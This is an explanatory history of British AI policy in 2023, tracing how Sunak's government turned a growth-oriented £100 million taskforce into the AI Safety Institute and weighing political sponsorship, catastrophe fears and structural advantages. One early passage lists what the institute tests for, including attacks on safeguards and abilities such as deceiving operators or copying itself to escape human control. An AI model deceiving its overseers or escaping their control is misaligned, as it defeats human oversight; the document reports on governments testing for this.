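# Why Britain built a government body to test frontier AI in 2023: Sunak's sponsorship, fear of catastrophe and structural advantages

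## What did Britain build in 2023, and how could one tell why?

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test leading artificial intelligence systems before their developers release them to the public. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister from October 2022 to July 2024, launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It began as a temporary team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in spring 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, calls the institute the first government body of its kind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with something comparable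 by the autumn of 2024.

The order of events is fairly clear, but the causes are open to dispute. Possible explanations include Sunak's personal attention, the alarm about AI catastrophe that spread in 2023, and advantages that Britain had long before either.

### Frontier AI, and why a state might test it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The states at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 signed a declaration that described the frontier as models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and Araujo and colleagues use that passage to define the institutes' field. The frontier moves as models improve, so a model can drop off it without changing. "Foundation model", the British government's usual term until September 2023, is broader. It covers any large model that a developer trains on a vast quantity of data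 and that others can adapt to many tasks, whether or not it ranks among the best. Only a few companies build at the frontier, largely because of the cost. Ritchie and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind the most capable models grows about fourfold a year. By mid-2023 it was therefore common to argue that a government could watch a handful of models and leave the rest of the industry alone.

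*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, lists four areas for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The first is misuse, meaning how far a model lowers the barriers for somebody who wants to mount a cyberattack, acquire a weapon or run a disinformation campaign. The second is harm to society, such as bias or manipulation. The third is a system's safeguards, which testers would attack by hand and with automated tools to see what it takes to break them. The fourth is abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

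Such tests can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but they cannot prove that it is unable to, because the testers may have gone about it the wrong way. The founding paper calls this the "evaluation-capability gap". Ministers therefore said that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. They also said that it was not a regulator.

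Companies already did some of this testing, but the UK government wanted to do its own. It objected that the companies shared no common standard and that nobody outside could verify their results. Testers on the public payroll would be free of commercial pressure. Some tests also require secret information, because judging a model's advice on weapons means knowing the right answer, which states guard closely. Finally, ministers doubted that they could make sensible policy for a technology they did not understand. Sunak put the case more bluntly in October 2023, when he said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework".

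Araujo and colleagues discuss critics who worry that such institutes duplicate existing standards bodies, and that staff who work closely with companies may lose their impartiality. A body without regulatory powers also depends on developers for permission to test a model before its release. The European Union instead gave evaluation to its AI Office, which also regulates the whole European AI market. The British ministers' reasons applied to every country whose citizens would use these models, so they explain why a government might want such a body, but not why Britain built one first.

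### Where British policy stood before

For five years British policy had mostly focused on other issues. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI reported that many hopes and fears about the technology were out of line with reality, and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the committee concentrated on algorithmic bias, privacy and the market power of big technology firms. It judged existing regulation sufficient and asked for a voluntary code under which companies would tell users when AI was making significant decisions about them. It also wanted Britain to hold a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019.

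In the same month the government and the industry agreed an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion. It led to an Office for AI to run policy, an AI Council of outside experts to advise it, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to promote trustworthy uses of data and AI. None of them was responsible for testing the most capable models.

The government had mentioned catastrophe before 2023. Boris Johnson, Prime Minister from 2019 to 2022, warned the UN General Assembly in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed directly. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) put its "first focus" on existing systems, but also stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as able as people across most tasks) that did not share human aims. It promised to assess long-term AI safety across departments, including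 how much technical expertise the government had, and to work with the security services and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic risks. A reader in 2021 could have seen the outline of a testing body in those two promises, but Britain did not build one until 2023.

Policy then moved, if anything, towards more mundane concerns. In July 2022 ministers told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones, and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In December the AI Council sent the government a memo that treated foundation models as a matter of industrial policy. The AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) summarises the memo as a call for rapid action to build national capability in these models, with the aim of international leadership.

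The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (29 March 2023) was the fullest statement of this approach. Existing regulators would apply five general principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to contest decisions) within their own sectors. There would be no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers thought regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature" and feared it would stifle innovation. They admitted that many regulators might lack the expertise to deal with AI at all. The government had considered catastrophic risks by then but gave them low priority. In a box on risk assessment, ministers proposed a central team to monitor high-impact, low-probability risks, and gave existential risks from AGI as an example. They also floated a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing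 power.

### What existed at each date in 2023

The Taskforce first appeared that same month, in a review of foreign and defence policy, and testing models was not its original purpose. The government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, earmarked the money for foundation-model infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but she meant the safety of systems that British businesses and hospitals would adopt. Later accounts obscure this change of purpose. Markson, in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, writes that the government created the Taskforce in April to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. That was its aim by the autumn, but it does not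 appear in the April announcement.

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a Lords committee. It launched on 2 November. By then the Taskforce had spent four months building its first team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

| Date in 2023 | What the government did | Who in government could test frontier models |
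|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Published the white paper, which left AI to existing regulators | Nobody |
| 24 April | Announced initial funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce | Nobody; the Taskforce had no chair |
| June | Appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and turned the Taskforce towards safety | Nobody yet; recruitment was about to start |
| September | Renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce | A new team, still growing |
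| 2 November | Turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute | A permanent institute |

Between late April and June, a programme to help Britain use AI became one to find out whether AI was dangerous. Any explanation of the institute has to account for this change of purpose as well as the funding.

### Three explanations

Political sponsorship is a senior leader's use of personal authority to give a project money, staff, speed and protection. On this account, the institute exists because Sunak wanted it. The Taskforce reported directly to him and to Donelan, and Ritchie and colleagues think that his Silicon Valley connections left him well placed to respond to the new models. If sponsorship matters most, evaluation capacity should grow under an interested Prime Minister or President and shrink or stall under an indifferent one. Capacity here means staff, money, computing power and access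 to models, rather than new names or speeches.

Catastrophic-risk salience is how much attention decision-makers give to the possibility of mass harm from AI. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and prominent scientists and company heads warned of AI's dangers through the following spring. None of this was peculiar to Britain. If alarm was the main cause, other states should have built testing bodies at about the same time, and governments' interest should rise and fall with later scares, whoever is in power.

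Resident companies, skilled workers, security agencies and the constitution are structural factors, which change slowly and do not depend on who governs. In 2021 the UK government claimed many such advantages for Britain, including more AI companies than any country except the United States and China, and second place behind the United States as a destination for AI researchers who move abroad. DeepMind, a leading laboratory owned by Google, is based in London. If such advantages decide whether a country builds testing capacity, the countries with the greatest advantages should build it, whichever party governs.

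That prediction fits Britain poorly, since the United States has more of nearly everything on the list. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's hold over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. An advocate of the structural explanation could reply that a country with plenty of expertise and little leverage might well specialise in testing and convening. The Lords committee urged something like this in 2018 when it asked for a "realistic role". But an explanation that can draw on weaknesses as well as strengths will fit almost any outcome, unless one says in advance which of them should matter.

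### Why Britain in 2023 cannot settle it

Most of Britain's slow-moving structural advantages were in place in 2021, and the government had by then stated its concern about catastrophe in an official paragraph about AGI. Britain did not build an institute until 2023, so these conditions were not enough, and the explanation must include something that changed after 2021.

Sunak took office in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later. Britain then had an interested Prime Minister and a frightening technology, on top of the advantages it already had. Under any of the three explanations, one would expect an institute in these conditions, so its creation does not favour one explanation over the others.

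The three explanations are compatible. Alarm may have caught Sunak's attention, and he may then have used advantages that another leader would have neglected. If all three factors were necessary, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit for the institute. One can still ask what would have happened without one of them, and whether later changes in the institute's capacity followed changes in sponsorship, fear or structural advantages. Answering those questions requires cases where the three did not all occur together, and three comparisons are worth making.

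Comparing Britain before and after 2023 holds its structural advantages nearly constant. The comparison is good for finding when policy changed and who was involved, but poor at separating the effect of Sunak's sponsorship from that of the fear of catastrophe.

Comparing Britain with other states does more to separate the effect of alarm from other causes, because every government saw the same chatbots and read the same warnings, while leaders and resident industries differed. But the states were also watching each other. Araujo and colleagues judge that the process that led to Britain's summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. Several institutes appearing within a few months could reflect a common reaction to frightening events, or equally several governments copying one. Timing and motive therefore have to be checked country by country, and Araujo and colleagues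 do not study why the institutes emerged.

The last comparison looks at the British and American institutes after their founders left office. Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, and in January 2025 Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, whose administration had set up the American institute. Both successors inherited a working institute along with their country's companies and security agencies, and both institutes had new names by the middle of 2025. This is the sharpest test of sponsorship, though one result would be easier to interpret than the other. If an institute lost its capacity when its founder left, sponsorship would look decisive. If it kept its capacity, sponsorship might never have mattered much, the founder might have hired people and signed agreements that were hard for a successor to undo, or the successor might have become a sponsor himself. A budget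 that a new government chooses to renew is therefore better evidence than one it has only inherited.

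## How did catastrophic risk reach the Prime Minister's agenda?

In late April 2023 Rishi Sunak offered £100 million to help Britain's hospitals, schools and businesses use AI. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other government, referring to the same £100 million. His idea of what the money was for had changed in those seven weeks, and the order of events rules out some of the possible causes.

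### A growth policy meets the warnings

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Ritchie and colleagues note that it differed in kind from the systems that had made DeepMind famous, which each did one job, such as playing board games. ChatGPT could write, code and answer questions on almost any subject, so it was a poor fit for a policy of leaving AI to each sector's regulator. The first political response was still economic. Inflation was high and productivity was growing slowly, so Sunak looked to technology for growth.

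The first organised warning that spring came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. In March it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. They included Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who had advised Downing Street, and Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the Taskforce. The letter also called for new AI regulators, strict certification and rules on liability for harm, none of which were in the white paper published at about the same time.

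The warnings then moved closer to government. On 17 April Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. That month Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* headed "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He warned that the race "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" and insisted that people were "not powerless" to slow it. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of the industry.

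The Cabinet also discussed AI in April. According to the UK government's summary, ministers agreed that the technology was transformative, that keeping the public's confidence was vital, and that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation. The summary does not mention catastrophe.

Officials may have taken catastrophic risk seriously before their ministers did. In mid-May Russell told *The Times* that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). Russell was campaigning for tougher rules, so he was not a neutral witness, but his claim fits the promises in the 2021 strategy and the white paper's passing mention of existential risk. If he was right, ministers had heard the argument for some time and had not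 acted on it. Then, in late May, the Prime Minister took up the subject himself.

### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The last phrase was not quite new in official papers. The white paper had used it as an example of the kind of unlikely danger that a monitoring team might track, whereas the joint statement used it for a risk that the Prime Minister had discussed with the heads of AI companies.

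Much of the statement still reflected the April policy. The chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce on better public services, and only the next sentence gave the Taskforce a role in AI safety. The statement did not mention testing models before release. Its wording ("the PM and CEOs discussed") does not show whether Sunak or his guests brought up existential threats.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) credits Sunak with raising the risks, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. By their account, the group talked politely about opportunities until Sunak surprised the visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit and persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test models before release.

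TIME's description matches a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, released on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so the dates do not fit. The March letter is a poor alternative, because it called for a halt to the work the three men were directing and did not make the comparison TIME describes. The date of the meeting is in little doubt, since the government dated its account 24 May and Sunak told broadcasters on 30 May that he had met the chief executives "last week".

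Published accounts leave open two plausible explanations for this. Organisers collect signatures before they publish, so the three men may have signed by 24 May, and somebody may have told Downing Street. Alternatively, TIME's sources, speaking long afterwards, may have merged the meeting with Sunak's reaction the following week. The account probably contains some hindsight in any case. TIME mentions a summit planned for November, but the government gave no date when it announced the event on 7 June, as Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported. TIME may simply have added the month for its readers.

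The choice between them affects what can be said about the summit's cause. If Sunak already knew of the statement and was already inviting guests, he planned the summit before the most alarming headlines of the year. If the sources muddled the dates, the summit could have been a response to those headlines, since he announced it eight days after the statement came out. The only certainty is that existential risk was on the agenda of a meeting with Sunak before the statement appeared, so the statement may have strengthened his interest but did not start it.

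In TIME's version, Sunak instigated the summit, while in Ritchie and colleagues' history he is closer to a receptive audience. They write that the three chief executives talked to him about the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Both accounts can be true if the chief executives floated the idea and Sunak took it up.

### From the extinction statement to London Tech Week

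The Center for AI Safety's statement called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed it, according to *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023). They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak shared the statement online that day and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned and that he wanted them to be reassured.

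The Prime Minister said very little in response to the warning of human extinction, and committed to nothing. The next day Hayward still described the government as "keenly light touch".

The pressure grew in early June. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research and was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, gave a television interview on 5 June. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his warning that, within two years, AI could be behind cyber or biological attacks that "kill many humans". Asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was "not zero", though he added that two years was an optimistic estimate of the time computers would need to surpass human intelligence. Meanwhile, the Labour opposition wanted ministers to bar companies from building advanced models without a licence.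 Lucy Powell, its digital policy spokeswoman, compared the idea to the rules for medicines and nuclear power. Sunak therefore had a party-political reason to respond, in addition to any fears he had.

The UK government announced the summit two days later, on the eve of Sunak's meeting with President Biden at the White House. At the summit, countries, companies and researchers would agree measures to "evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks. The announcement also covered global companies expanding their AI work in Britain and new university scholarships. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the plan, with the extinction statement fresh in their minds. This describes the mood but does not show whether the panic led to the summit or only made it easier to announce.

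Sunak gave the fullest account of his new position himself on 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). He began with growth, tax, visas and his government's rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm. He then said caution was needed because "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks up to "the most extreme". His plan had three strands, which were safety research, the summit and, last, better public services, which had featured heavily in April. Under the first, he announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models.

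Sunak was less definite about extinction than his plans might suggest. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reported that, when asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse by "bad actors". He then mentioned "capability overhang", meaning that a system might be able to do things its makers had not foreseen. He called this concerning and said it led to significant risks "that some would call existential".

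His October speech, published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), followed much the same order. He announced that the government was publishing its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He listed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism and crime, and finally the gravest possibility, which he assigned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases". Sunak may have feared extinction more than he said in public, but a government that thinks a chatbot might help somebody build a weapon already has a good reason to test it.

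### Did alarm create the £100 million?

Fear of catastrophe probably did not prompt the government to create the Taskforce. The AI Council had already asked for a national effort, and the government announced the Taskforce in mid-March, before the pause letter. When the funding followed on 24 April, the government cited research suggesting that widespread use of foundation models could triple the rate of national productivity growth, and a forecast that they would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade. It also promised the first pilots in public services within six months.

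People watching for a safety programme did not see one in the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Pieters (2023) posted the news, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users had worried about AI catastrophe for years, and concluded that the primary motivation appeared to be economic growth. The government then changed how it described the money.

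| Date in 2023 | How the government described the £100 million |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Investment in foundation-model infrastructure and public service procurement, to build "sovereign" capability |
| 24 May | Start-up funding for a Taskforce that would help to improve public services and would also advance AI safety |
| 12 June | More funding for AI safety than any other government was providing |
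| September | Money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI" |

The government's focus shifted only partly from growth to safety. In April, after the pause letter and Hogarth's essay had come out, ministers were already saying they wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". The letter and essay may have influenced that announcement, but its safety promises were mostly about products that people could trust. In September, a minister told the UK Parliament about the Taskforce's new "frontier" name but still described the £100 million in the same terms as in April. The government never publicly renounced its original aim.

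Sunak could redirect the money quickly because the Taskforce barely existed. It answered to him and Donelan, and the government did not expect to name a chair until the summer. When he decided that safety mattered more, he already had a budget and could pick a chair suited to that priority. He chose Hogarth later in June. Without the fund, he would have had to find the money first. The government had committed the £100 million as part of its growth policy, and alarm about AI then helped to determine how it was spent.

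### Who persuaded Sunak?

Only Sunak could say what persuaded him, and people who dislike the result have tended to credit whichever influence they distrust most. The dates give reason to discount some of these claims.

Among the advisers on the public record, Clifford was especially well placed because he was there before and throughout the Taskforce's change of focus. The government named him as adviser to Sunak and Donelan on 24 April, when the Taskforce was still mainly about using AI. At an Effective Altruism conference in London, he told the audience that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk that were familiar to them. He encouraged them to consider joining the government, but warned that hyping the apocalypse did not usually work with policymakers.

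Sunak's answers at London Tech Week look like the product of that approach, since he put misuse first and treated extinction more cautiously. This suggests that Clifford influenced him, but many other people put the risks in the same order, and nobody has published Clifford's private advice. Clifford's work also went beyond catastrophic risk. According to a TIME profile, he led negotiations at the summit and then worked for the Labour government on a plan to use AI for economic growth.

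The companies had access to the government and a motive to influence it. Hassabis spoke beside Sunak on 12 June, and Hughes described Hassabis as a government adviser on AI. In his speech that day, Sunak presented Google's decision to unite its AI division in Britain under Hassabis as a national success. Critics thought the companies gained from the new emphasis on catastrophic risk. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talk of future "frontier" models made the big firms indispensable to the discussion and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, called it "a real regulatory capture story".

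Aitken and Miotti disagreed about the risk of extinction. Miotti worried about dangerous AI but complained that people who shared his worry had become too close to the companies. Sunak's own explanation partly supports the critics, because the warnings impressed him by coming from the pioneers. But the Taskforce was not simply what the companies wanted. According to TIME, officials soon asked for the models' weights and the companies refused.

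The most contentious claim, which critics were making by September 2023, is that effective altruists and their funders pushed existential risk up Britain's agenda. Effective altruism is a movement with roots in Oxford that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider preventing human extinction a top priority. One of its main funders is Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics could point to its grants to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement and then became a partner of the Taskforce. Other partners had similar funding. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank with donors from the same circles, had presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's advisers. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for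 the Study of Existential Risk, thought that people with such deep connections to the AI companies could not be objective regulators.

A government spokesperson disputed that the effective altruism movement had influenced its AI policy and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. Responding to the claim that the movement served AI companies, Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the groups his foundation funded supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said that she too worried about companies dominating the debate and had pressed for more independent experts at the summit. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, said that its think tanks had petitioned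 the government for years. He was not sure that they had become any better at it and thought instead that "the world's gotten worse."

Belfield had an interest in playing down his allies' power, but the chronology supports him. The think tanks were already at work in July 2022, when ministers told regulators to ignore "hypothetical" risks, so their constant pressure cannot by itself explain the sudden change in policy. Much of the critics' evidence, including the choice of partners and the approach to Sunak's advisers over the summer, also dates from after 12 June. It is better evidence of who carried out the new policy than of who persuaded the Prime Minister to adopt it.

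The extinction statement, by contrast, was a case of real influence. The Center for AI Safety, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, provided a sentence signed by company heads and short enough for a Prime Minister to share. But the same sentence was available to every government in the world. In weighing these accounts, it also matters that Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the think tanks that critics placed in the network.

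### Growth, technology and legacy

Sunak was interested in AI before the warnings of 2023. He told London Tech Week that he had doubled the number of AI scholarships as Chancellor (finance minister) under Boris Johnson because he already recognised the technology's potential. At the event he also praised the entrepreneurs he had met in California, where "the sky is the limit", and regretted that British founders were less ambitious. Growth was one of his government's five priorities.

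These motives explain what the government did in April better than what it did in June. A leader who only wanted growth would have left the £100 million where it was. But Sunak could take up safety without abandoning growth. Donelan had argued in April that businesses and the public would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and in June Sunak said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He made the same connection in the UK government's announcement of Hogarth's appointment, where he spoke first of the chance to grow the economy and then said that the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to make AI safe. Britain also could not match American spending on models, but £100 million might be enough to lead in safety.

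Sunak's wish to be remembered probably played some part. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, judged that he used the summit both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure a political legacy. That is a commentator's inference, but Sunak's June speech gives it some support. He ended the speech by describing a letter in the British Library in which Charles Babbage, the Victorian computing pioneer, thanked the Chancellor of the 1830s for funding his machine. Sunak hoped that researchers visiting the library in 200 years would find that his own government had shown the same vision. The wish for a legacy explains the summit more easily than the testing team, since few voters would ever hear of a model evaluation.

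Others suspected that Sunak wanted a job in the technology industry. According to Fortune (2026), many people expected him to quit Parliament after his defeat in 2024 and take a lucrative post with a Californian technology company. The magazine concluded in March 2026 that he had proved the sceptics wrong, and that month he appeared at an event in Birmingham about AI and the growth of small businesses. His conduct since leaving office is weak evidence of his motives as Prime Minister, but his interest in AI, at least, outlasted his time in Downing Street.

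By June 2023 Sunak had heard several proposals for reducing the dangers he described. The pause letter's signatories wanted companies to stop training larger models, Labour wanted licences, and Clifford wanted global regulation. Sunak instead chose voluntary access to models, a team to test them and a summit. In October he still said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Although he had accepted much of what the alarmed scientists said about the danger, he adopted few of the restrictions they wanted on companies.

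## How did the Taskforce turn the Prime Minister's backing into money and staff?

When Sunak promised in June 2023 that Britain would study the dangers of frontier AI, DSIT, the department responsible, employed one researcher who had worked on such systems, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his doctorate in April after Donelan recruited him. By the end of October the Taskforce claimed a research team with 150 years of combined experience, eleven partner organisations and a director from the Prime Minister's office. Its founders had a model to follow from the pandemic.

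### The vaccine model

Ministers said in April that they had modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, and in June the government promised Hogarth "the same agility and delegated authority". As Chancellor, Sunak had seen the Vaccine Taskforce from the Treasury, which agreed the budget for Britain's vaccines.

The Vaccine Taskforce began in April 2020 with much the same weakness that DSIT had three years later. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), it was a small team of civil servants in the business department who knew little about the drug industry or recent vaccine research and had no close relationships with the manufacturers. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave them a board of outside experts, which met the team every two weeks. In May, Boris Johnson appointed the venture capitalist Kate Bingham as chair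 and set her objectives in her letter of appointment.

Bingham's team mixed officials with recruits from industry and universities. They reviewed about 200 possible vaccines and estimated that each had at most a 10 per cent chance of working, so they signed deals for seven, negotiating each separately. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to give people a regulated Covid vaccine outside a clinical trial. Commenting on the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines*, its head, Gareth Davies, said the government had worked "quickly and effectively".

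The Vaccine Taskforce's "delegated authority" was limited. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, a panel of four ministers took all the key spending decisions, and the usual civil service accountability rules applied. The outsiders' influence came from judging the vaccines and negotiating with the companies. The Treasury agreed £5.2 billion for their work in July 2020, 52 times the AI Taskforce's initial fund.

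It is hard to know how much this arrangement contributed to the Vaccine Taskforce's results. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* praises the taskforce's "excellent work", but lists it beside Britain's clinical research base, its existing expert networks, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, and an inventive regulator. The AI Taskforce could copy the outside chair and the access to Downing Street, but it had no comparable body of public researchers to call on and no equivalent of a licensed vaccine to mark when its work was complete.

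The Vaccine Taskforce did not last long after the emergency. In August 2021 the government made it a joint unit of two departments. In June 2022 the health secretary announced that its core functions would move to the UK Health Security Agency to preserve its "innovative approaches", as Markson (2022) reported in *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*. It closed that September. The agency took on vaccine supply as a permanent function, and the Office for Life Sciences took on the work of building up manufacturing in Britain. The Vaccine Taskforce had asked for something more ambitious in December 2020, when it sent ministers a report calling for a permanent national system to develop, make and supply vaccines. The public did not see the report until 2024, according to Wise (2024) in *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency*.

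Anyone copying the model in 2023 could see that a Prime Minister can create such a body in weeks and that a later government may divide it up. This time Sunak moved sooner, announcing a permanent institute when Hogarth had been in post for about four months.

### Where the £100 million went

The April announcement described the £100 million as "initial start-up funding" and gave no period for spending it. Ministers named two uses for the money, model infrastructure and AI for public services, but did not say how it would be divided between them. About £900 million for supercomputing came from a separate budget, on which the Taskforce was to have a say. On 24 May, the day the AI companies' chief executives came to Downing Street, a junior minister's written answer to the Commons still presented the Taskforce as a way to accelerate Britain's AI capability (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

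On 12 September, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, at the first public hearing of its *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, that the money was going "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". Baroness Harding remarked that £100 million would buy quite a lot of them and asked how many he had, and he answered that he had ten. When the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether all the money would go on salaries, he replied that he was only describing the spending so far.

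Even if the ten researchers had each earned £200,000 a year, a very high salary for a British official, and had all started on Hogarth's first day, their pay for his first eleven weeks would have come to only about £420,000. The Taskforce also had civil servants to pay and outside organisations to work with, and Hogarth did not give the cost of either in his progress reports. Still, most of the £100 million was probably unspent when the institute took over in November.

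Ministers gave Parliament no better breakdown of the funding. Later in September, a member of the Lords asked how the government was helping the Taskforce to build frontier models. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it was not competing with the companies to build them. He said the Taskforce would support the safe use of foundation models across the economy and evaluate the risks at the frontier, but he did not say how much money each job would get. The Taskforce had no separate public accounts because its spending counted as DSIT's.

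The share of the money that went to evaluation in 2023 is therefore unknown. In December Donelan told MPs that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". Her comparison must have rested largely on what the government had promised, since the team was six months old and had started with one researcher. The size of the fund gave Hogarth a good answer to anyone who doubted that the government was serious, but he was short of staff.

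### An investor as chair

Hogarth had founded a technology start-up, Songkick, and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of the AI industry since 2018. He became chair in mid-June, unpaid, and kept his job at Plural. He was formally a direct appointee of the Technology Secretary, a post ministers can fill without an open competition, but he reported jointly to her and to Sunak. He told the Lords that his instructions were to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government decide on guardrails. The link to Sunak also gave the project some continuity as the Technology Secretary changed from Donelan in April to Chloe Smith by the time Hogarth took the post, and back to Donelan by September.

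Hogarth's investments posed a potential conflict of interest, because the Taskforce would test models made by Anthropic, in which he held shares, and its findings could affect their value. Sarah Munby, Permanent Secretary (the most senior official) at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, went through his whole portfolio with him. The department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what they agreed. His investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. He sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, and arranged to make no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company outside the scope. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had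 a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his business contacts.

These terms were stricter about his own shares than about his fund. Hogarth stayed out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the Taskforce's scope, but he could hold an indirect interest in such companies through funds in which he was a passive minority investor. He told the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and selling valuable shares to do it.

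When the government announced Hogarth's appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools, but it did not name the companies. In September Stowell told him that publishing the arrangements would protect him, and he agreed, though he preferred to wait until the sales were complete. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, raised the subject again in December at a hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. Munby told her that running updates on private shareholdings could move the market. When Long Bailey replied that MPs would just have to take her word for it, Munby said that this was how the government's conflicts process usually worked. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months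 after Hogarth's appointment and three months after Sunak left office.

### The director, the adviser and the board

Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, came straight from Sunak's staff, where he had led the domestic private office, which handles the Prime Minister's papers and decisions on home affairs. Earlier he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team during the pandemic's first year and managed work on Brexit. Hogarth, who admitted he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", needed somebody who knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall. He publicly thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott and compared the new director's energy to that of General Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb.

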